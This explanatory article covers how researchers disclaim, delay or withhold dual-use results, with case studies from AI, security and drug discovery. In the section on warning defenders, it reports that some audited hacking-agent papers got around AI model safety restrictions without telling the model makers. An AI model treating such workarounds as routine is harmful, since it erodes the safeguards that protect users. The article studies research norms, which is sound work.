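# Disclaimers and Norms for Withholding Risky Research Results

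## What makes a research result risky to publish

Some research results are risky to publish because a finding that helps a doctor or a security team would also help someone who means to do damage. The great majority raise no such concern, and scientists normally publish what they find. Researchers with a risky result can attach a *disclaimer*, a public statement that others could misuse the work or that they have left something out for that reason. They can add a *mitigation*, a step that makes misuse harder or defence easier, such as a tool for spotting forgeries. Or they can *withhold* all or part of the result because of the harm it could do. Nuclear physicists faced this choice in the 1930s and 1940s, computer security researchers from the late 1980s and virologists in the early 2010s. Shevlane recounts these cases in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how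 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) share their work. The AI field began experimenting with restricted release in 2019.

### Three terms that overlap

A *dual-use result* is a finding, method or tool that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In 2021, for example, a conference invitation led Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a company that writes software for finding new medicines, to consider how someone might abuse their work. The software normally penalises molecules that it predicts to be toxic, and the team reversed the scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the system produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and thousands of structures that the software rated as more toxic still, and the team had used only public data,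 as *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes. Nobody synthesised or tested the new molecules, so the experiment is no evidence that they would work as weapons, but it did show how little change a medical tool needs before it can be used to look for toxic molecules. The team published the finding as a warning and withheld the operational details.

The term "dual-use research of concern" began as a label for life-science work that could serve biological warfare, and writers on AI later borrowed it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The US government has since replaced its 2024 rules on dual-use research of concern with a policy approved on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.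 Instead of that phrase, the new text, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), uses two headings for the riskiest work: "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and "international research of concern".

An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Information Hazards* (2011), leaving out false information because the ways a lie can hurt people are mostly obvious. An information hazard can exist without any new result, whereas "dual-use" describes a result. Suppose that defence planners talk in public about viral weapons far more than about explosives or chemicals. Even if every fact they mention is already in a library, an adversary with countless ways of doing harm learns which one the experts fear most, and his search becomes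 much shorter. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. He does not argue for a general policy of secrecy. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

The third term, *capability-relevant result*, is peculiar to debates about AI. It means a finding that would help others build more powerful AI systems, whatever its purpose. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network design tested on translation from English into German and French. It trained faster and translated better than older designs, and its code was put online. The design was of little use for poisoning or fraud, but it greatly affected AI development. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less computation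 developers needed by 2023 to reach a given level of performance, compared with the older type of network that the Transformer displaced. The innovations it could account for multiply to a gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and everything else apart from Chinchilla scaling contributes roughly 2.6. Chinchilla scaling, a later and also openly published correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data, contributes 3.7. Two open publications therefore account for most of the gain, although the exact factors are extrapolated from experiments on very small models and could be well off.

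Whether that makes the Transformer paper hazardous depends on what one expects from more powerful AI. Bostrom calls this kind of risk a *development hazard*, where progress in a field can lead to bad outcomes even if no particular enemy exploits it. His example is early work in quantum and particle physics, which physicists pursued out of curiosity and which laid the foundations for the atomic bomb.

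Research meant to improve safety can also produce risky results. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for cases where safety work also makes AI systems more capable in general. Training a language model on people's preferences, with the aim of teaching it human values, also tends to make it cleverer because people prefer cleverer answers. Making a model more truthful has a similar side effect if the researcher does it by raising the model's accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure both the gain in safety and the change in some standard index of general ability. They give the example of anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs, which researchers can improve without substantially improving the underlying model. This test is of limited use in deciding whether to publish, because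 it measures what a method does now and not what others will later build on it. For example, a translation benchmark score from 2017 would have given little idea of what the Transformer would later make possible.

### The parts of a result

A research result has several parts, and authors can publish some and withhold others. The least detailed part is the fact that something works. It contains no instructions, but anyone who learns it knows that the effort can succeed. Bostrom points out that such a demonstration, as with the nuclear bomb, can make a successful imitation more likely. The next part is the idea, a general approach that can be stated in a sentence or two, such as using a fission reaction to make an explosion. A suitably prepared developer may be able to work out the rest from the idea alone.

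The full method describes the work in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat it, but turning it into a tool that anyone can use takes more work. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video. Its inventors described the technique but did not share their code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

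Code and data make a result easier to misuse, and authors can treat the two differently. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* focuses on restricting data, to stop people from using generative models to design dangerous molecules. It ranks possible misusers by their means, from laypeople, to groups like Aum Shinrikyo (the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995), to states, which might rebuild the missing data themselves.

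The finished artefact, either a trained model or a ready-to-use tool, comes last. Websites began offering realistic synthetic faces to any visitor more than a year after the underlying technique appeared. People setting up fake accounts then no longer needed any skill or had to steal photographs that a reverse image search could trace.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the largest difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who these people are depends on what is published. For a deep insight, they are strong research teams that had just missed it. For code, they are weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. For a trained model, they are anyone who could not have afforded the training. An author who withholds only the model therefore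 hinders people who could not afford to train one, but hardly hinders strong research teams. The obstacle may also be temporary, since a paper published without code often prompts other people to write some.

An author who withholds a result can publish it later, but she cannot recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this asymmetry an "access ratchet".

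### Why AI papers come with working machines

AI researchers build the thing they study, and Shevlane observes that onlookers can take it and use it. In most other sciences, a paper doesn't give readers the object it describes. Someone who wants to use a paper about a virus, for example, still needs a laboratory.

The practice of sharing code and models grew out of ordinary scientific norms. In a typical project, researchers train a model with some change to the usual method, measure how well it performs on standard tasks, and report the result in a short conference paper. They share the code, which serves as a record of the experiment like a biologist's lab notebook, so that others can repeat the work. They also upload the model itself, because no other description of it would be as exact. It consists of a file defining its structure and a long list of numbers, the *weights*, which record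 the strength of the connections inside the network. Shevlane writes that AI systems have a kind of "diplomatic immunity" as they spread around the world, because people first treat them as scientific evidence and only later, if at all, as machines that might be dangerous.

Readers can run the code and produce a similar model themselves when training is cheap, but when it takes weeks and thousands of dollars or more, colleagues generally expect the authors to release the trained model, since nobody could check the claims otherwise. This expectation is awkward because it is strongest for the models whose release saves a misuser the most money. It also extends to areas where misuse is the obvious worry. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of papers on AI agents that carry out hacking, found that most of the papers released their code, though 43% did not.

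Companies with a product to sell have found a way to let others use an artefact without uploading it for them to copy. When OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 in 2020, customers sent text to the company's computers and got text back, but never received the weights. OpenAI could set rules on use and cut off people who broke them.

### The case for openness

The oldest argument for publishing is that other people can check the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) traces it to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942 listed the open sharing of findings and organised scepticism among the norms of science. AI researchers put those norms into practice through public benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and the release of code and data. But in a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment (keeping the aims and behaviour of capable systems acceptable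 to people), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are limited evidence of a general rate. If the pattern holds, though, withholding a method in that field removes a safeguard that was already weak.

Credit is a more personal reason to publish. Shevlane describes how a paper at a major conference brings status, and how job advertisements ask for first-author publications and company laboratories consider them for promotions. Once a paper is out, nobody owns the knowledge in it, and its authors can demand only a citation. Researchers who withhold a result give up their profession's main reward, while any benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it.

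Publication also lets people who have never met build on each other's work. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared science to a crowd assembling one jigsaw puzzle, and the comparison suits AI, where papers are short, narrow and quick to appear. A group that withholds a result slows down everyone working on the same problem, including those with the best intentions.

Withholding results also affects who holds power over the technology. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn that less sharing could leave a few rich research groups and nations in control of AI, and that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Bostrom, who takes dangerous knowledge more seriously than most, quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's similar argument that insiders draw status from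 their access to secrets, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist that secrecy is necessary. Openness lets outsiders see what a laboratory is working on, and they can hardly hold it to account otherwise.

The last argument is that publication can also help prevent misuse, because people who defend against attacks need to know about them. Computer security researchers have long argued over how best to tell them. Supporters of *full disclosure* publish a software flaw at once to force the maker to act. Supporters of *responsible disclosure* tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Either way, the public eventually learns of the flaw. This works well for software because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against assuming that disclosure works as well in other fields. A warning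 about a virus helps defenders much less if nobody can make a vaccine for it.

### From full publication to silence

Openness is the default in AI research, but Whittlestone and Ovadya note that few researchers or laboratories always release a system that others can run, and that many papers lack the detail needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons are often practical or commercial. Withholding work because it could cause harm is more contested, and authors who consider it have a range of options.

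| Choice | What the authors do |
|---|---|
| Full publication | Release the method, code, data and any trained model to everyone at once |
| Publication with a disclaimer | Publish, and state that others could misuse the work or that something is missing for that reason |
| Staged release | Publish weaker versions first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse |
| Access on request | Give the sensitive parts only to applicants they approve, sometimes on conditions |
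| Existence disclosure | Announce that they have a result without saying how they got it |
| Silence | Publish nothing, not even the fact that there is a result |

OpenAI chose staged release for its language model GPT-2 in 2019, as Shevlane recounts. Authors can also combine the options, as Urbina's team did when it published its finding about toxic molecules but withheld the operational details. Ovadya and Whittlestone separate the decisions involved into what to release, when, and to whom. To decide when, authors can fix a date in advance, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique.

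## How authors signal that their work could be misused

A disclaimer can be a sentence at the end of a paper, a notice shown when a program starts, or a clause in a licence. Authors often write disclaimers for people other than those who might misuse the work.

### Five kinds of disclaimer

The simplest signal is a statement that the work carries a risk. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the harm their papers might do. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes many of these discussions. One team wrote that using its method on real data might raise ethical questions, but that this was "an indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect" of the work. Another warned that its algorithms' guarantees hold only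 if the assumptions behind them are correct, which is a warning about failure rather than misuse. Authors wrote these statements mainly for the reviewers who had to check them, and gave people trying to prevent misuse very little to act on.

Other disclaimers ask people not to misuse the work. sqlmap, a free program that finds and exploits a common flaw in website databases, prints a notice when it starts. The notice warns that attacking a target without consent is illegal, that users are responsible for obeying the law, and that the developers accept no liability. The warning is addressed to people who might misuse the program, though nothing in the program enforces it, and the liability statement is for anyone who might later sue.

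A licence can turn a request not to misuse a work into a legal condition. BigScience, an international group of researchers, released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids uses such as spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who shared the model had to pass on the same restrictions. Such terms matter most to companies and other developers with a reputation and assets to lose, and do little to deter anonymous fraudsters.

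Authors can also report that they have left something out. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it said it was holding back the full model because it worried about malicious uses. This helped other researchers, who learned what was missing and why, but everyone else also learned that the missing part was worth having.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and anyone could check whether it did. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), which sets the rules for a leading computer security conference, required a much vaguer commitment. Authors had to attest to the organisers that "the team's next-step plans (e.g., after publication) are ethical".

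Sometimes a conference committee writes the disclaimer instead of the authors. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship. The researchers had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. After a long debate, the committee of the networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper with its own statement at the top flagging the controversy.

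### From a proposal to a requirement

The idea of making authors discuss harm gained ground in 2018 with a post by twelve computer scientists from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that authors discuss negative impacts as well as positive ones. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reissue of the post, compares their field to a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of a treatment and ignores its side effects.

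Authors would have to support each claim about impact with references, including references from outside computing. As a rough test of which harms authors could reasonably be expected to cover, the group suggested that they address any harm that was relevant to their paper and that the press had reported widely. Reviewers in many fields could apply the standard to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules, and cite the post as their reason.

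Hecht and colleagues argued that reviewers should not block harmful papers. If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, its authors should first describe technologies or laws that could reduce the harm. The conference should then publish the paper even if the likely harm still outweighed the good. But researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should later find it as hard to get a job or tenure as someone who had plagiarised, they said. They made an exception for grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund work that would hurt them.

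In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, published the same year, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that in rare cases researchers should not publish. Scharre gave the example of a harmful finding that was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. A paragraph about harms would do little good in such a case, because the paper would already have revealed what was difficult to discover.

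Hecht and colleagues argued that authors already predict the effects of their work whenever they claim it will benefit society, and could put the same effort into predicting harms. This was their reply to the possible objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea two years later. Its 2020 call for papers required a statement of each paper's broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", covering both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was theoretical could write that it had no foreseeable consequences for society. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, about 9% of submissions lacked the statement and most of the others had one of about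 100 words, but every accepted paper had to include one in its final version.

The organisers gave mixed messages about what would happen to a paper with a poor statement. They promised in their FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. In practice, reviewers flagged worrying papers, and the organisers sent those with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

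Older forms of review come earlier in a project. University ethics boards review studies of human subjects before they begin, and funders ask about a project's effects on society, mostly its benefits, before they pay for it. NeurIPS asked nearly all authors about harms as well as benefits, but only after the work was complete, when their answers could affect only what they published.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which included a question about negative effects on society. The 2025 checklist also covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short justification. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires a statement instead. Its 2025 instructions repeat much of the NeurIPS wording from 2020, but they also supply the kind of boilerplate that Hecht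 and colleagues had expected authors to write. Papers that raise only the usual issues can use a sentence stating that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

### The rules at security conferences

Computer security researchers came to the question differently, through arguments about experiments on other people's machines. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces the change at four leading conferences through 99 calls for papers and 20 interviews. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) followed in 2015, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) in 2017.

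In 2021 IEEE S&P accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux without asking its maintainers. Several interviewees thought the outcry helped persuade conferences to set up ethics committees. USENIX Security then required an ethics section for 2025, which surprised many authors. It rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing.

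*Recognition Without Mitigation*, the audit of papers on hacking agents, compares six conferences' rules for 2026. In the table below, "conditional" means a conference encourages an item or requires it only for some papers. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS are the European and Asian counterparts of IEEE S&P and ACM CCS.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Analysis of harms and benefits | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse |
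|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Not listed |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not listed | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Not listed |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

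All six venues reserve the right to reject a paper that does not deal with ethics adequately. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, so they could reject a paper for failing to meet a standard they have not spelled out.

USENIX set the most detailed requirements. Authors had up to a page to identify everyone the research might affect and list the harms they had and had not reduced. They had to give their reasons for doing the research and, separately, for publishing it. If they had found a security flaw, they had to say whom they had told and what had happened since. USENIX also ruled out the common shortcuts of citing a similar earlier paper and relying on approval from a university ethics board. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* refers authors to the same policy but requires an ethics section only when a paper raises ethical concerns. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security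 and Privacy required the section in every paper but let authors with nothing to report write "None".

In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX dropped the strictest rule and now strongly encourages the ethics section instead of requiring it. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can recommend rejection. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little analysis, and want authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had warned that too many rules would lead people to have language models write the section.

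The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks for more discussion of misuse than it did in 2026. Papers that present new tools, including new kinds of attack, should discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. "None" is still an acceptable entry for other papers, but the organisers now encourage authors to explain how they reached that conclusion. Smaller conferences borrow these rules, as Financial Cryptography and Data Security does in *Ethics and Etiquette* for its 2027 meeting.

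Security conferences also expect authors to share the code and data behind a paper or explain why not. One reason USENIX accepted for 2026 was that attackers might use a method before defenders had protection. Reviewers assessed each explanation, and under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, authors who failed to convince them had to share the material or lose the paper's place at the conference. ACM CCS suggests sharing a partial or redacted version that still lets reviewers check the method. An author with a dangerous tool may therefore have to justify both publishing the work and withholding the code, in separate appendices.

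### Rewriting an empty disclaimer

Suppose that a team has built Parrot, an invented program that copies a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. The copy is good enough to pass the voice checks that some banks use on the telephone. The team's draft paper ends with the words "This work could be misused." That is true of a kitchen knife as well, and a bank that reads it learns nothing. A better version names the misuse and the person most likely to attempt it:

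> Someone could use Parrot to pass a bank's voice check and empty a customer's account. The people most likely to misuse it are fraudsters who already have stolen account details but could not build a program like this themselves.

Once the team has named the misuser, it can work out what to withhold. These fraudsters need a program that runs, so the team should hold back the trained model and the code. The disclaimer should admit that a good speech laboratory could rebuild both. It should also give a date, because otherwise readers cannot tell a delay from a refusal:

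> We describe the method and report all our tests, but we are withholding the trained model and the code until June 1, 2027. A skilled laboratory could rebuild Parrot from this paper before then. On that date we will publish both or explain publicly why we have not.

The team could have written everything up to this point without speaking to anyone. For the rest, it has to have contacted the banks:

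> On November 2, 2026, we sent our results to the five banks whose checks Parrot passed. Four have replied, and two have changed their checks. We have not contacted other banks, and their customers may still be at risk. Banks should stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and should call customers back on a number already on file before moving money.

The sentence about other banks describes the kind of unmitigated harm that USENIX wanted authors to list in 2026. *Recognition Without Mitigation* recommends that papers on hacking agents also explain how better AI models would change the risk. Parrot could add that ordinary voice software is expected to catch up within two years, so the delay gives banks time to prepare but does not remove the danger. If the researchers had not contacted any banks, better wording would not help. They would have to write that they had told nobody, which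 might be enough to make them contact the banks.

A specific disclaimer can also help someone misuse the work. The team can safely write that voice checks can be fooled, since fraudsters already know this. Naming the five banks would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would show a fraudster where to start. The team should give those names to the banking regulator and leave them out of the paper.

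## What disclaimers change and what they leave unchanged

A disclaimer can reduce harm only if writing or reading it changes what someone does. The author might reconsider while writing it, or a reviewer might demand changes. After publication, defenders might protect themselves, officials might write better rules, and a would-be misuser might lose interest. Researchers have studied the effects on authors, reviewers and defenders fairly closely, and the effects on officials and would-be misusers much less.

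### Making authors think again

Writing a disclaimer can lead an author to reconsider only if she spends time on it, can imagine how her work might be misused, and still has a decision to make. Because conferences ask for disclaimers so late, she might withhold or delay her code, but she is unlikely to give up the paper.

The largest test so far came in 2020, when NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers in effect declined to answer, including a quarter of the theory papers and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The other three-quarters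 of the theorists wrote something, though most could probably have skipped it.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms and found that the average statement used words for "positive" 4.6 times and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "strength" appeared about twice as often as words for "limitation". They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of the listed words. Deliberate misuse was a minor theme, with "malicious" appearing 113 times in the whole collection and "privacy" 403 times. Some authors may have confused the requirement with the impact section of a grant application, where the aim is to sound useful.

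In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked authors how they had written their broader impact statements. Of the 50 people who answered the online survey, 37 had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters believed that the statements had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong feelings either way are probably over-represented.

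Asking earlier does not solve the problem by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council required nanoscientists applying for funding to list a project's possible harms. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about small risks such as laboratory safety, and some later told interviewers they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other fields. Only 16% of the NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had sought any outside support.

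Authors may have thought more about harm than a thin statement shows. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. They concluded that published ethics sections leave out many of the discussions that authors may have had. The papers tended to report ethics board approval, protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure, all of which an author can document with a form or an email. The papers seldom weighed harms against benefits. So the reasoning that matters most for a dangerous result may be the least likely to be published, if authors do it at all.

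### Giving reviewers something to act on

Reviewers have more power than readers because they can hold up a paper until its authors change it, but they first have to notice the problem and agree that it is one.

In 2020, 13 NeurIPS papers went to ethics advisers, and the conference accepted seven of them only on conditions. Some authors had to remove a dataset, which can protect the people in it. Others had to discuss risk more clearly, which only improves the disclaimer, and the value of a disclaimer depends on who reads it next. It is unclear how much the impact statements contributed, since a reviewer can object to a dataset without one. The conference rejected four papers outright, and *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that outsiders could not tell why. The authors might have broken professional rules, or the conference might have disliked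 their research questions.

The following year's review was larger and produced better evidence. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for 105 ethics reviewers to examine. The organisers set conditions for eight papers, all of which they eventually accepted, and rejected one other. They meant the reviews to educate authors, not to police them, and some authors significantly improved their papers as a result.

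The conference was also testing how consistent its decisions were by having two independent committees judge the same 882 papers. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a paper received an ethics review therefore depended mostly on who read it. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions by keyword and found papers on generating faces and voices that nobody had flagged. A paper like the one on Parrot, the invented voice-copying program, could easily have gone unflagged. When two ethics specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem.

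More flags did not make the ethics review clearer. In 2022 reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main part of the conference, but 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Over 112 were flagged without explanation. Some participants still did not know whether a technically sound paper could get rejected for an ethical problem alone. A specific disclaimer could help by showing reviewers what to check, but authors whose work most needs checking have the least reason to write one.

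### Warning defenders

A warning helps defenders if it reaches someone who can fix the weakness and tells them something they did not know. The best evidence on how often papers do this comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the audit by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien that supplied the comparison of conference rules in the previous section. They examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each of which presents an AI agent that attacks computer systems and reports how well it did. They found 35 by searching a publication database and the other 19, all preprints, among work citing two early papers in the field, one of which was their own.

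Happe and Cito scored every paper on eleven dimensions drawn from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two AI models coded the same papers, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. The table gives the number of papers at each level for nine of the dimensions.

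| Dimension | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Who is affected and how they benefit | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 4 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Recognition of dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Effect of better AI models | 2 | 7 | 45 | 0 |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Review by an ethics board | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
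| Disclosure of new software flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | 0 |

The other two dimensions record choices that do not fit such a scale. One is whether the authors released their program. Half of the papers gave readers something they could use, either the source code (21 papers, 39%) or the instructions given to the AI model (six papers, 11%). Four papers (7%) said that they were withholding the code, or limiting access to it, for security reasons. The remaining 23 (43%) did not mention whether the program was available, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

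The last dimension is the safety restrictions that AI companies build into their models. In nine papers (17%), the researchers got around these restrictions, and none of the papers mentions telling the company. In another three, the researchers chose a model because its restrictions were weaker. Warning a defender would have been easy in these cases, since the researchers knew which company had made the model and the company could have changed it. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers now see such workarounds as routine, and they trace the practice to the two early papers, including their own.

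Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised that others could misuse the work, and eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if it involved disclosing a flaw or a workaround to whoever could fix it, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that recognised the risk of misuse, 24 (77%) reported no concrete countermeasure and 15 (48%) reported no countermeasure of any kind. Precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network, were described in 49 of the 54 papers (91%). Those precautions prevent accidents in the laboratory but don't prevent misuse by someone who downloads the program.

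Of the papers that recognised dual use, 52% gave defenders at least generic advice, such as keeping systems well secured, compared with 9% of the papers that did not, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p=0.001). For concrete countermeasures the figures were 23% and 4%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight (p=0.12). Happe and Cito write that the difference disappears, but only eight papers reported a concrete countermeasure, so the audit could easily have missed a real difference. It therefore leaves open whether authors who warn about misuse also do more to prevent it.

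The size of the overall gap also depends on how one interprets what the papers leave unstated. The most charitable reading assumes that all 23 papers that don't mention their code withheld it on purpose, that generic advice counts as a countermeasure, and that anyone who isolated the experiment understood the danger. On that reading, 52 papers count as recognising the risk and 38 as acting on it, and the ratio falls from about four to one to 1.4 to one. But this credits many authors with motives they never stated. Generic advice has some value in this field, because most of the agents use attacks that defenders already know. Only one paper reported a new software flaw, and its authors told the maker.

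### Informing officials

Prunkl and colleagues hope that impact statements will reach policymakers. Researchers often see a technique's possible uses years before a regulator does, so their warnings could shorten the delay between an invention and the rules for it. This would work only if the statements were candid and someone in government collected and read them.

Ashurst and colleagues collected 1,898 statements and found the same concerns repeatedly, mainly privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. An official can learn from such a survey which worries are already common among researchers. The survey is much less useful for finding a danger that only one team has noticed, and it cannot reveal one that an employer would rather not discuss. Such omissions could be common, since more than 16% of the papers had an author from Alphabet, Google's parent company. An official who relied on statements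 that left out the worst risks might get what Prunkl and colleagues call a false sense of security. The 2021 checklist made the material harder to collect, because authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper.

None of these studies traces a law or regulation to an impact statement. The clearest institutional effect came from the review process and was on other research organisations. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus.

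### Deterring misusers

A warning might deter a misuser who cares what its author thinks or has something to lose by ignoring it. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, by Widder, Nafus and colleagues, examines a project where most of the likely misusers had neither reason to heed a warning. Its volunteers maintain a free program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. An earlier survey had found that 96% of the deepfakes online in 2019 were pornography made without the subject's consent. The project's web page prominently states that the program is for ethical uses and that the team refuses to support others. Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, and interviewed eleven of its developers, moderators and users.

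Interviewees felt little responsibility for what strangers did with the program. Some pointed to its open-source licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose. A project leader lamented that this left him with no control, although he had helped choose the licence. Others thought their own work made no difference, because rival programs existed and deepfakes would have spread anyway. One contributor said blaming the project would be like blaming the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive picture. A few argued that spreading the tool protects the public, because people will trust video less as they see more fakes.

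The team had considered adding a filter to block pornographic images, or a watermark to mark videos as fake. The leaders decided against such restrictions because anyone could delete them from open code. They also feared that users would move to an unrestricted copy run by people with no rules. One participant disagreed, arguing that most people who want to make this kind of pornography have no interest in how the program works, so a filter would stop many of them and only good programmers would get past it. His argument fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that skill often determines who can misuse a result. If he is right, a filter would have prevented more misuse than the team's disclaimer.

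The statement had other purposes. One leader said it was a response to trouble with the platforms the project relied on. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts the code, had put it behind a login page. A user thought the statement would keep journalists from mistaking the team for blackmailers.

The rules have some force in the project's own forums, where moderators ban anyone who asks for help with pornography. This denies technical help to the people who need it most, but users who know the rules keep quiet. One leader said, "they're not going to tell us". Another leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to improve the software. Eleven interviews cannot show how many people the statement deterred, but no interviewee described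 it as a way to stop a determined user.

### Careless publication or a useful habit

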